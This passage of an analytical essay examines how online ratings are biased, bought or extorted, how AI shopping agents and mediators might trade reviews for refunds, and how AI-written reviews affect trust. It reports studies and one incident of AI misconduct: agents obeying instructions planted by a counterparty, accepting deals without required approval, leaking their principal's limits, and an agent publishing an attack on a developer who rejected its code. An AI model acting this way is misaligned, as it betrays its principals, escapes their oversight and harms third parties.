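Many buyers still complained without leaving a negative rating. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) cites data on 44 million American transactions from October 2011, more than three years after the reform. Buyers left negative feedback on 0.39% of them and opened a formal dispute on 1%. A buyer who gets her money back through a dispute may see no point in leaving a bad rating, and Digitopoly suggests that others feared harassment or a lawsuit.

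Biased ratings can still be useful, as long as bad sellers collect more complaints than good ones. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) used eBay data to model how buyers learn from the site's ratings. They found that after 25 transactions, buyers could tell a good seller from a bad one with more than 95% accuracy, despite the bias. Traded ratings are a greater danger than buyers being equally polite about all sellers, because bad sellers have the most complaints to buy off. If they bought off enough of them, their records would look like everyone else's.

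### Paying people to write reviews

American consumer-protection rules forbid rewards that depend on praise, such as a gift card for a five-star review. Reviews obtained this way also add little information, since a reader can't tell a sincere five stars from a purchased one. A reward for any review, good or bad, could make ratings more accurate by encouraging reviews from people who would otherwise say nothing. Based on Dellarocas and Wood's figures, a reward that made satisfied and dissatisfied buyers equally likely to report would lower the share of positive ratings from 98% to 79%, the share of buyers who were actually satisfied.

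Cabral and Li (2012) tested such rewards in field experiments on eBay in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*. They offered some buyers a rebate for leaving feedback and varied how fast the items shipped. The rebates produced slightly more feedback. According to the published version, larger rebates produced hardly more feedback than small ones, and did not speed up feedback or attract higher bids.

The rebates had more effect on what buyers said. When an item shipped slowly, buyers who had been promised a rebate were less likely to leave negative feedback, even though they would have received the money for a complaint too. Cabral and Li explained this as reciprocity, with buyers returning a kindness. They concluded that feedback can be bought but that it will be biased.

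This finding also matters for ordinary refunds. A seller who refunds a disappointed customer without mentioning ratings has done nothing wrong, but the customer may feel grateful and not post her complaint. Ratings could therefore leave out some bad experiences even if every buyer and seller refused to trade ratings.

Li, Tadelis and Zhou studied a more carefully designed reward in *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (2020). The Chinese marketplace Taobao let sellers promise a rebate to buyers who wrote informative reviews. Taobao used software to judge whether a review was informative, regardless of whether it was favourable, and guaranteed the payment. Items with these rebates sold nearly 30% more and tended to come from better sellers.

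The offer can work as a signal because it is more attractive to good sellers than to bad ones. Suppose two sellers each pay $1 per review for 100 reviews. A seller with 95 happy customers gets 95 good reviews and five bad ones for her $100, while a seller with only 60 happy customers gets 40 bad reviews for the same amount. Shoppers can therefore reasonably treat the offer as a sign of quality before anyone has written a review. The signal fails if sellers can secretly make payment depend on praise, so the scheme relies on Taobao to decide who gets paid.

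*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, by Fradkin and Holtz, reports an experiment in which Airbnb itself offered guests coupons for reviewing their stays at randomly chosen places that had no reviews yet. More guests wrote reviews, and the additional reviews were more negative on average, the opposite of what Cabral and Li had found after slow shipping.

The source of the money may explain the difference. An eBay buyer who took a rebate and then complained hurt the person who had paid her, whereas an Airbnb guest owed the host nothing for the coupon. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

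The Airbnb coupons also show that additional honest reviews do not always improve a market much. The extra reviews did not increase the number of nights hosts sold. A place with no reviews will often get some without coupons, so a rewarded review may only give guests information they would soon have had anyway.

### How kindness pushes ratings up

Ratings can inflate even when nobody pays for them. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden studied an online labour market where employers rate freelancers. They found that average ratings rose over the years by more than improvements in the work could explain. They argue that this happened because employers don't want to harm the people they rate.

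How much a rating harms someone depends on what everyone else is getting. A four-star rating does a freelancer no damage on a site where the average is four stars, but if the average is 4.8, it makes her look worse than her competitors. A kind employer who thought her work was decent but unremarkable will therefore give five. Each employer who does this raises the average a little, which makes four stars more harmful and gives the next employer a stronger reason to give five. The process slows down only when nearly everyone has the top rating, and by then readers can learn very little from the ratings.

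The labour market also asked employers for private feedback, which freelancers could not see, and employers were more critical there. When the site later began showing freelancers' combined private scores to other employers, those scores started to rise too. Anonymity protected employers from angry replies, but once their answers had consequences, they worried about the freelancer's livelihood.

Traded ratings would speed this up. Each time a seller buys off a complaint, the average rises slightly, so the remaining complaints stand out more and L increases. Sellers then have reason to offer more to buy off the next complaint. A seller can survive a few bad reviews on a site where most products have 4.2 stars, but where they all have 4.8, the same reviews may push a product well down the page.

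### Sellers who pay, buyers who threaten

Some sellers already pay to have bad reviews deleted. Android Authority's *Amazon sellers found offering bribes, hounding customers for leaving bad reviews* (2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into the practice. Katherine Scott, a customer in New York, bought a $10 oil sprayer that had about 1,000 good reviews and an average of 4.5 stars. She wrote in a review that it did not work properly. A week later the maker's customer service team emailed her to offer a full refund and ask her to consider taking the review down. The team warned that it would send more emails if she did not reply.

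Scott asked for the refund but would not delete the review, and the company refused to pay. Another representative then offered her $20, twice the price of the sprayer, and wrote that "a bad review is a fatal blow to us". So the company had been offering the refund as payment for deleting the review, and it thought the deletion was worth at least $20. It offered other customers more than twice what they had paid.

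Amazon bars sellers from contacting customers outside its site, and it is supposed to withhold customers' details from them on orders it ships itself. Sellers got round this by hiring firms to find customers' email addresses, in one case for up to $60 each. At that price, a seller who also pays $20 for a deletion spends $80 to remove one complaint about a $10 item. Scott reported the emails to Amazon, which promised to look into them but did not get back to her. Amazon removed the seller only after the Journal asked about the case.

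Scott's persistence is probably unusual. Cases like hers prove that the practice exists, but they come from people who refused the deal. When a customer takes the money and the review is removed, a journalist can find no trace of the deal on the product page.

Buyers can also start the bargaining by threatening a bad rating unless the seller gives them something. Bolton and colleagues heard eBay sellers complain of such threats while studying retaliation, but they found only anecdotes and judged misconduct by buyers a smaller problem than misconduct by sellers. Even so, a false threat can be very effective against a small seller.

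On Amazon, a single bad rating can put a small seller's whole business at risk. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) explains that Amazon tracks each seller's order defect rate, which counts negative seller feedback, claims under Amazon's purchase guarantee and credit card chargebacks. Sellers with a rate above 1% may lose the right to sell. A single one-star rating brings the rate to 1.25% for a seller with 80 orders in the period that Amazon counts, but hardly changes it for a seller with 8,000.

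In March 2026, an account named Xander_Amazon posted guidance for threatened sellers on Amazon's own seller forum. Sellers may not offer a refund, a discount or anything else in return for removing or withholding feedback, even if the buyer proposed the deal. Those who do so risk suspension. The guidance recommends five steps:

1. Reply promptly and politely, and ask about the problem without discussing the threat.
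2. If the complaint is genuine, resolve it on its merits.
3. Report the threat to Amazon and keep the messages.
4. If the buyer posts the bad rating anyway, reply to it publicly.
5. Ask Amazon to remove the rating if it contains a threat or profanity, or if it concerns delivery that Amazon handled.

Several sellers thought this advice was useless. One wrote that reporting threats to Amazon "does jack", and that resolving the complaint of someone who has threatened you amounts to paying a ransom. Will Haire, who runs an agency for Amazon sellers, said that Amazon was becoming stricter with sellers but was still inconsistent in how it treated abusive buyers. Another seller had success reporting the buyer's message with the button beneath it and telling the buyer about the report. In that seller's experience, the buyer never wrote back or left the feedback.

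The fifth step has become less useful since July 2025, when Amazon began to let buyers rate sellers with stars alone. A rating without words contains no threat or profanity, so the evidence of extortion will usually be in the messages. Sellers also cannot appeal these ratings through the normal process and have to report a violation instead.

Amazon's rule also has a problem that better enforcement would not fix. A customer with a broken kettle who writes "refund me or I'll leave one star" may be owed the refund, and a seller who pays it is following the guidance, but a customer with a working kettle can send the same message. The seller often can't tell whether the kettle is broken, and may decide that a $25 refund is cheaper than finding out. According to the guidance, buyers often reconsider a bad rating once a seller has resolved the problem. If the kettle was broken and the buyer withdraws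 the bad rating, the next buyer loses a warning even though both sides followed the rules.

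## Would an AI agent trade a rating for a concession?

Katherine Scott turned down $20 to delete her review of an oil sprayer, but most unhappy customers never receive such an offer. Getting money out of a seller takes emails, phone calls and patience, which isn't worth the trouble for a cheap item. An AI agent can do this work for almost nothing, so many more buyers could receive offers like Scott's, with software deciding whether to accept them.

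### What each side stands to gain

Suppose a bad review would cost a seller $20 in later profit. The seller comes out ahead by paying anything less than $20 to prevent it. The buyer comes out ahead if the payment is more than it costs her to haggle for it, counting her time and annoyance. So a trade benefits both sides when

buyer's cost of haggling < refund < seller's loss from the review.

If a seller gains only from refunds below $20, a person whose haggling costs $25 won't bother. But if an agent can haggle for 50 cents, any refund between 50 cents and $20 leaves both sides better off, and two equally skilled bargainers might settle at about $10.

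Later shoppers bear the loss. If the review was worth $100 to them in total, the deal costs them far more than the $19.50 that the buyer and seller gain between them. The shoppers would be better off paying the buyer $20 themselves to keep the review up, but they don't know about the negotiation and nobody represents them in it.

Some buyers turn down these deals because they want to warn others, which raises the lowest payment they will accept. Scott's minimum was evidently above $20. An agent told only to get the money back has no reason to demand extra for giving up the warning.

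Cheap haggling also makes weak claims worth pursuing. At 50 cents a try, demanding $10 is profitable if more than one seller in twenty gives in, whether or not the kettle is broken. Sellers can often ignore a customer who will probably never get round to writing a review, but they have more reason to believe an agent's threat because the agent can post one in seconds.

### Bargaining over a basketball jersey

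The most direct evidence comes from a role-playing exercise that researchers ran first with people and then with AI models. For *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,061 people from more than 75 countries to argue about a $75 basketball jersey. The buyer has ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey for a terminally ill nephew, received another player's, and posted a negative review to protect other customers. In the seller's version, the listing never named a player and the buyer may be trying to get a lower price. Each has learned that the other posted an insulting review. They negotiate by message over a refund, apologies and whether each will take down their review.

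Before starting, participants divided 100 points among these issues by how much they cared about each. They could earn a bonus of up to $3, depending on how many of their points they secured. A buyer who put 70 points on the refund and 30 on an apology would therefore lose no points by deleting her review.

Hale and colleagues use such a trade as an example of a win-win, in which the buyer cares only about the refund and the seller cares only about getting the buyer's review removed. They measure the scope for joint gains on a scale from 0, where both sides have identical priorities, to 1, where their priorities do not overlap. This pair would score 1, but the score is based only on the buyer's and seller's priorities, so it does not include what later shoppers lose.

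About 18% of the disputes ended with one person walking away, compared with 3.5% in an earlier bargaining exercise without a grievance. This typically happened when the seller met the buyer's anger with more anger, so anger kept the reviews in place, as it did on eBay. In one dialogue that Hale and colleagues print, the seller offers to remove one review if the other is removed too, the buyer replies with an insult, and the talks collapse.

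In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) ran the same dispute with AI models playing both sides, 250 times for each of four models. People walked away in 13% of the human disputes used for comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never did, while GPT-4.1-mini walked away in 18% of its disputes, GPT-4.1 in 22% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 53%. All four models expressed more anger than the people did. Claude expressed the most, yet it kept bargaining. A model's angry language may therefore not protect reviews as human anger does.

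In a Claude dialogue that Kwon and colleagues print, the buyer first complains about the wrong jersey and the seller's insults. It eventually gives up the refund and removes its review in return for an apology and the removal of the seller's review. If the buyer's account was true, the public record lost an accurate warning at no financial cost to the seller.

A follow-up study, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), compared how people and models conduct the argument. People spent more of their messages on the facts, especially early on. The models, which again included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, moved to proposals sooner and made more concessions. Agents assigned more agreeable personalities also won fewer points, a pattern not seen among the human participants. An agreeable shopping agent might therefore give up a review for little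 in return.

The researchers' instructions explain part of this behaviour. In the 2026 study, they told agents to offer a trade-off whenever they rejected a proposal and to negotiate over at least three of five issues. Two of the five were the reviews, so an agent could avoid them only by negotiating over the refund and both apologies. The experiments show that models can trade reviews when someone puts reviews on the agenda, but not whether an agent would raise the subject itself.

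The researchers reported points and walk-aways, but not the share of agreements in which the buyer's review came down. A more useful test would give an agent the goal of getting a refund for a broken kettle, leave reviews out of its instructions, and count how often it brought them up.

### Mediators that suggest the trade

Marketplaces could also use AI to settle disputes between buyers and sellers. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested this with the jersey dispute. GPT-4o played the buyer and 164 people played the seller. Some pairs had a GPT-5 mediator, some had a human volunteer from a crowdsourcing site as mediator, and some had no mediator. The mediators were told to help the two sides reach an agreement that benefited both.

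In one of these disputes, GPT-4o wrote "I can't remove my review without compensation" and asked for a partial refund, an apology and the removal of the seller's review. The AI buyer thus explicitly made removing its review conditional on concessions, although the researchers had made the review one of the issues in the negotiation. The human seller at first offered a full refund for the returned jersey if the buyer removed its review, then took offence at the demands and refused to negotiate further.

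The AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38% of the points where they could have spoken, compared with 7% for the human mediators. One suggested a partial refund, with both sides "updating your reviews to reflect the resolution". An update can be harmless if other shoppers can still read that the seller sent the wrong jersey and then refunded half the price. Another suggestion combined a full refund with "neutral resolution updates" from both sides, which would give shoppers less information.

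The participants' priorities show why reviews are attractive to trade. On average, sellers gave 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to removing the buyer's review. GPT-4o had the average priorities of earlier human buyers, with 57 points for the refund and 14 for keeping its review up. Giving a full refund in exchange for the review's removal would leave the average seller about 9 points worse off. With a half refund, the seller loses about 19 points but gains 30 from the removal, while the buyer gains 28.5 and loses 14. Both gain overall, so an agent that is good at maximising points should find this deal.

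Hale and Gratch found some evidence that AI mediators helped pairs achieve larger joint gains than human mediators did when large gains were possible, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Disputes ended in a walk-away 47% of the time with an AI mediator, 58% with a human one and 54% with none, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The AI mediators reduced sellers' negative emotions, while the human mediators did not. If anger stops people from trading reviews for concessions, a mediator that calms them could make such trades more common.

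### Loyal agents and careless ones

Trading a review for a concession can be what a loyal agent ought to do for its customer. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested AI agents against five duties that American law places on human agents: loyalty, staying within their authority, keeping confidences, honesty and diligence. The 1,764 scenarios included refunds for defective products and disputes with hotels, but none involved bargaining over ratings. An agent owes all five duties to its principal or carries them out on the principal's behalf. Even the honesty rule prohibits only false claims, so it might stop an agent from posting insincere praise but not from deleting a true complaint.

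Liu counted an episode as a success if the agent reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The 17 models had success rates from 6% to 75%, while a simple program following fixed rules succeeded in 92% of episodes. Across the models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach.

In 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model, agents revealed the worst terms their principal would accept. A seller who learns that an agent would take 50 cents to drop a $20 complaint has no reason to offer more. The payment then does little to discourage bad service, because disappointing that buyer now costs the seller 50 cents instead of $20.

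Agents also accepted terms or shared documents without the required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes, so a customer who asked to approve any change to her reviews could not be sure her agent would check with her first. When the other side's message contained a planted instruction, some agents followed it in 5% to 57% of episodes. Liu's planted instructions were to share identity details or accept an offer, but a seller could also plant an instruction to delete a review. If the agent followed it, the seller would get the review deleted without making a concession.

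Liu tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The leading commercial models would probably leak fewer secrets and get better prices, but greater loyalty to the customer would not make them more considerate of later shoppers.

The quality of the agents also affects who gets the $19.50. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models haggle over the prices of products such as cars and electronics. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If the same is true when agents bargain over reviews, sellers with good agents could buy silence cheaply. Customers may not realise this is happening. Liu cites a pilot at Anthropic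 in which agents traded for employees, and the users of weaker models did not notice they were getting worse deals.

### No documented case outside the laboratory

There are no known public reports of a shopping agent trading a rating in a real purchase, either on its own initiative or on a customer's instructions. This is only weak evidence that it isn't happening, because agents capable of it have been on sale for only a few months and their deals would be as hard to detect as deals between people.

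People use AI to pursue refunds and to negotiate. In WSOC-TV's *‘Amazing’: Customer says AI helped her get refund* (2026), Suuz Martines credited AI with helping her get one. Kern (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* that CarEdge, which helps people buy cars, offers automated negotiation with dealers. But AI does not always make complaints more effective. In *Using AI to write complaint letters?*, Couch-Friedman (2026) warns from experience as a consumer advocate that travellers who use AI to write to airlines, hotels and cruise lines often go wrong.

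The closest real incident involved software development. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking a developer after its code for matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, was rejected. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent's operator denies telling it to attack the developer and admits not reading the post before it was published. The operator had mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want".

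The agent was retaliating and did not offer to withdraw the post in return for anything. Still, if the operator's account is true, the agent damaged someone's reputation after being refused, and nobody had told it to. People may supervise shopping agents just as loosely, since they use them to avoid doing the work themselves.

### How much harder it becomes to spot a bad seller

The damage from traded ratings depends heavily on which sellers trade for them. Suppose bad sellers displease 40% of their buyers, good sellers displease 5%, and every buyer leaves an honest rating. A bad seller's customer is then eight times as likely to complain as a good seller's (40% divided by 5%), so a shopper who sees a complaint should multiply her odds that the seller is bad by eight. Praise is less informative, and she should multiply those odds by 0.63 when she sees it (60% divided by 95%).

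The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much a typical rating tells her. It is the average change in the logarithm of her odds from one rating of a bad seller. If a bad seller's complaint rate is b and a good seller's is g, it equals

b × ln(b/g) + (1 − b) × ln((1 − b)/(1 − g)).

A shopper needs fewer ratings when this number is larger. The table shows what happens if buyers turn 80% of their complaints into praise in return for concessions. The last column shows roughly how many ratings a shopper would need to go from even odds to 100-to-1 odds that a bad seller is bad.

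| Who buys off complaints | Complaints about bad sellers | Complaints about good sellers | Divergence per rating | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 5% | 0.556 | 8 |
| All sellers | 8% | 1% | 0.099 | 47 |
| Only bad sellers | 8% | 5% | 0.008 | 570 |

If all sellers pay, shoppers need about 5.6 times as many ratings as they would if nobody traded. A complaint is still eight times as likely to concern a bad seller, but complaints are much rarer. If only bad sellers pay, shoppers need about 69 times as many ratings, because a complaint is only 1.6 times as likely to concern a bad seller. If one buyer in ten leaves a rating, a bad seller would disappoint about 2,300 people before the record reached 100-to-1 odds, compared with about 33 if nobody traded.

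The loss is smaller if buyers delete their complaints, as in the jersey dispute, instead of replacing them with praise. Shoppers would then need about three times as many displayed ratings if all sellers paid, and about 16 times as many if only bad sellers did.

Real markets would probably fall between these cases. A good seller also gains from paying $10 to avoid a $20 loss, and may have more future business to protect. But buying off complaints breaks the rules on sites such as Amazon, and sellers who already cheat their customers probably worry less about that. Some honest sellers on Amazon pass up profitable fake reviews, which supports this.

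These calculations also assume that shoppers know about the trading and adjust for it. Suppose a shopper who doesn't know about it sees 25 ratings of a bad seller, two of them complaints. She still multiplies her odds that the seller is bad by 8 for each complaint and by 0.63 for each piece of praise, and ends up about 600-to-1 confident that the seller is good. More ratings would make her more confident in this wrong conclusion.

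### Why agents might leave ratings alone

Developers could train their models to refuse these trades. The rule would need to allow some updates, because a buyer may reasonably revise a review after the seller has fixed the problem. For example, an agent could be allowed to add that the seller sent a replacement, but not to promise that update in exchange for the replacement. The jersey experiments provide little evidence of whether current models would refuse, because the models were playing a part in a fictional dispute in which trading reviews was a normal move.

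Marketplaces can also forbid these trades, as Amazon does. Agents that negotiate through a marketplace's own message system leave a written record that the marketplace can search, but an agent that can make phone calls could negotiate with the seller outside that system. Sellers may also refuse to deal with agents. Kern points out that a car dealer controls which channels it uses and the conditions of its offers, so it could shut out a customer's agent.

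Agents may also need threats less than people do. In Liu's tests, the rule-based program secured on average 70% of the gain available to a faithful agent by sending evidence such as receipts, asking for a supervisor when the other side claimed its offer was final, and never revealing its limit. Liu had programmed the other side to respond to these methods, and real companies may be more stubborn. But if the methods work on real companies, a customer with a broken kettle can get her refund without mentioning a review, and a seller has less reason to fear that every complaint is the start of extortion.

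Agents reduce the effort of trading a rating for a concession, but they also reduce the effort of complaining, which could lead to more public complaints. Suppose that ten out of every 100 disappointed buyers now post a complaint. If agents raised the number willing to complain to 50 and sellers bought off 40 of them, ten complaints would still appear. Shoppers would see as many warnings as before, and sellers would have compensated 40 disappointed buyers. That outcome depends on agents posting complaints when no deal is available. If they pursue only refunds, the extra complaints stay private, and the trades remove some that buyers would otherwise have posted.

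## What changes when software writes the reviews?

"AI review" can mean three different things. A customer who has owned a kettle for a month may ask a chatbot to tidy up her review of it. Her shopping agent may review the kettle on its own, before anyone has used it. Or the seller may generate a thousand fake reviews. All three could produce the same words, but later shoppers could learn what the kettle is like to use only from the customer's review.

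### Putting a customer's opinion into words

Many people have honest reasons for using AI to write a review. McGraw Hill's *Fake Online Reviews Become More Common with AI* points out that some want better grammar and others are writing in a second language. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) treats such reviews as generic in wording but true to the customer's own rating.

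The study assumes this rather than showing it, and the assumption can fail. Suppose the customer types "kettle fine, bit loud" and the chatbot returns 100 words about the quick boil and the sleek handle. She posts them because they sound better than hers. The star rating is still right, but she has unintentionally posted a partly fake review, which describes things she never noticed and buries her one useful remark near the end.

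A better tool would ask her how loud the kettle is and whether the noise is getting worse. Many reviewers could use this kind of help, because most reviews contain very little detail. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found that 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products averaged 30 words.

Websites differ on whether to allow AI text. Since April 2023, Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs, has offered some paying members a tool that writes their applications, and employers can't see who used it. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, banned AI-generated posts soon after ChatGPT came out, though *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the enforcement as imperfect. A review site that copied the ban would exclude honest customers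 who use AI to help them write in a second language, as well as people who use it to cheat.

Honest customers who use AI to write reviews also risk not being believed. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites 13 experiments in which disclosing AI use reduced people's trust. In Dibia's own study of 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers, some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow writing. Shoppers may ignore a true complaint if the customer has polished it until it sounds like a chatbot wrote it.

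### Reviewing a product nobody has used

An agent that ordered a kettle can compare the delivery date with the promised one, check the price charged, time the seller's replies and record whether the customer returned the kettle. If the customer photographs it, the agent can also check the colour and model against the listing. An agent could use its own records to judge three of the four things that eBay's buyers rated anonymously, all but the accuracy of the item's description.

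A shopping agent can't know whether a kettle makes water taste of plastic, whether a pair of shoes pinches or whether a handle will last two years. At best it can pick up hints from returns and later orders. If a customer returns size 8 shoes and orders size 9, the shoes probably run small. If she buys another kettle after four months, the first one may have broken, or she may have needed a present for someone. Other shoppers can use these facts if the agent reports them as they are, but would be misled if it turned them into a star rating.

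An agent that has to rate a product it hasn't used will need some basis for its rating, and the easiest one to find is the product page. Suppose a kettle has ten reviews: four five-star reviews that the seller bought and six honest three-star reviews. The average is 3.8. Ninety agents then read the page and each give the kettle four stars. The kettle now has 100 reviews and an average of 3.98, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

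The copied ratings also make the mistake harder to correct. If ten more owners each give an honest three stars, the average falls only to 3.89, rather than to 3.4 as it would have without the agents' ratings. The long list of reviews makes the kettle look well tested, which would also help it with AI buyers like those Allouah and colleagues studied.

### Whether people can tell

AI-written reviews can pass as human, which is what a seller who generates them in bulk needs. Meng and colleagues showed 288 British adults 50 reviews, half of them real reviews from Amazon and half written by OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers had told the model to vary the length, use some slang and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance, and judged 64% of the AI reviews to be real. They rated their confidence at 67 out of 100 on average,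 but the more confident participants were no more accurate. Seven AI models did no better than the people.

The participants were most suspicious of reviews with high star ratings. Among these, they caught more of the AI reviews but also rejected more of the genuine ones. A fake complaint about a competitor's kettle is therefore more likely to fool shoppers than fake praise for the seller's own kettle.

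Real shoppers may do worse, since these participants knew there were fakes. But 25 reviews from one model are a small sample of what AI can write. The participants also had to judge who wrote the words, not whether the opinion was real, so a customer's honest review would have counted as fake if a chatbot had worded it.

People do about as badly with other kinds of writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews such studies. In one, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts. In another, 45 mental-health clinicians could not tell AI advice from an expert's. Practice may help with longer texts. Dibia cites research in which people who wrote with AI every day were very good at identifying AI-written non-fiction. But familiarity with AI made no difference in Meng and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because short reviews contain few clues.

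### How many reviews AI writes

Max Spero runs Pangram Labs, which makes an AI detector. In Retail TouchPoints' *There's a Plague of Fake AI Reviews Coming*, he reports that the detector flagged 909 of nearly 30,000 reviews of Amazon bestsellers, or 3%, as AI-written. Many of the flagged reviews carried the verified-purchase label, and 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the other reviews.

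Spero's company gains if retailers worry about AI reviews, and his article urges them to adopt detectors. When so few reviews are AI-written, many of those flagged by even an accurate detector can be human-written. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the human reviews, nearly a third of the 909 it flagged would be mistakes. A detector also can't tell whether a seller used AI to make up a review or a customer used it to correct their grammar.

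McGraw Hill cites a study of 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services but doesn't say who carried it out. The study found more than 10 million fakes and more than 2 million reviews written at least partly by AI. On those figures, people were still writing most of the fakes, even if all the AI reviews were fake.

AI probably encourages fake reviews more on sites where anyone can post without buying, because writing the text is a larger part of the cost there. On Amazon, the main cost of a bought review is the product that the seller gives away, so generating the text with AI saves little.

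Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for AI reviews without using a detector. They collected 13.8 million reviews from Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses, and compared the weeks before and after each of ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. Trustpilot marks some reviews as verified because it can link them to a real transaction. General changes in customers' mood should affect verified and unverified reviews alike, but fakes should appear mainly among the unverified ones.

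After announcements of new AI models or price cuts, the share of one-star ratings rose by 0.34 percentage points more among unverified reviews than among verified ones, and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points more. New models accounted for most of the change, and price cuts alone had little effect. The shift was strongest three to five days after an announcement. Lerman and colleagues think some businesses were using the new models to attack competitors.

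The extra one-star ratings have other possible explanations. Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and its filter may catch invented praise more often than invented complaints. Dissatisfied customers may also have used the new models to write complaints they would otherwise have skipped, in which case some of the extra ratings were honest. Neither the number of reviews nor their similarity to one another rose measurably, though a large increase in machine-written text might be expected to raise both. The study is decent evidence that better models change what people post, but it can't show how many reviews AI writes.

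### When good writing costs nothing

A long, careful review used to be weak evidence that the writer was sincere, because few people would spend ten minutes describing a product they had never used. Suppose one review in ten is fake, and that 30% of genuine reviews are detailed, compared with 10% of fake ones, which hired writers produce in a hurry. A detailed review would then have only a 3.6% chance of being fake.

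If the hired writers start using AI, 90% of their reviews might be detailed. If customers keep writing as before, a detailed review would have a 25% chance of being fake, and readers would have the most reason to suspect the most conscientious customers. If customers also use AI and 90% of their reviews are detailed, the chance goes back to 10% and readers can't use detail to judge sincerity.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured a loss of this kind in job applications. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024, and had an AI model score a large share of them from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on an application got higher scores, though the average time was only about a minute and a half. A score one standard deviation higher improved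 an applicant's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Among the people employers hired, those with higher scores were more likely to finish the job and earn five stars.

Before ChatGPT, applications on the site scored 5.2 on average. Those later written with the site's AI tool averaged 11.9, and the ones that took the least time tended to score highest. The scores no longer predicted who would do the job well. Employers still treated a better score as worth about $15, so some were probably paying for scores that no longer indicated quality.

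Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market as it was before ChatGPT, but without written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of applicants 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

AI writing may damage reviews less than it damaged job applications, because most reviewers, unlike applicants, have nothing to gain from what they write. Reviews also contain facts that other owners can confirm. If five owners independently report that a lid leaks by the hinge, it hardly matters whether software worded their reviews. A verified purchase still costs money, even when software writes the review.

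In another way, shoppers are worse off than those employers. As the applications lost their value, employers relied more on applicants' records on the site. The value they placed on a reputation score one standard deviation higher rose from $28 to $46. Shoppers who stop trusting written reviews can't fall back on star ratings, because a fake review usually comes with fake stars. They would have to rely on familiar brands, independent tests and generous return policies, which would make it harder for a good new seller to get started.

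### Reviews that nobody writes

Reviews can also become less useful because people stop writing them, for instance when the shop's request for a review goes to the agent that placed the order. Suppose a shop gets 100 reviews from every 1,000 orders. If agents start placing half of those orders and only one in a hundred of the customers who use them leaves a review, the shop gets 55.

The fall in posts on Stack Overflow may be a warning for review sites. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites where ChatGPT should have had less effect. Two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at, and two served Russia and China, where it was not officially available. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative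 to the other sites. New and expert users alike posted less.

The later decline was far steeper. Stack Overflow received 1,442 questions in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, its busiest month, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). ChatGPT is one cause, but the site also had a reputation for hostile moderation, and the number of questions had already dropped by 28% between 2020 and 2022. If that earlier decline had continued at the same rate, Stack Overflow would have received about 820,000 questions in 2025 instead of the 109,000 it did receive.

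Easy questions disappeared fastest. Han and colleagues classified a sample of questions about the programming language Python and found that basic ones fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to under 7% three years later. The decline was mostly in common topics, where an AI model had plenty of earlier answers to learn from. Reviews might follow the same pattern if people hand over routine purchases to AI agents first. They would then stop reviewing products like toothpaste and phone cables but continue to review cameras and prams.

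Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, found no similar decline on Reddit. They compared 26 communities where people ask for practical advice, such as legal or medical help, with 90 hobby communities. They estimated that posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones in the six months after ChatGPT's release, and they ruled out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts were not common enough to hide a substantial decline. They also object that the 25% estimate for Stack Overflow includes the effects of anything else that affected only that site.

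Neither site is a close match for reviews. Programmers stopped posting questions because they could get the answers elsewhere, but customers write reviews to warn people, thank a seller or let off steam, and an agent doesn't take away any of those reasons. Reddit's example suggests that people will keep talking to each other in public when they want to. The greater danger is that customers who would have replied to a request for a review never receive one, and agents could solve that by passing the requests on.

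### Agents that ask every owner

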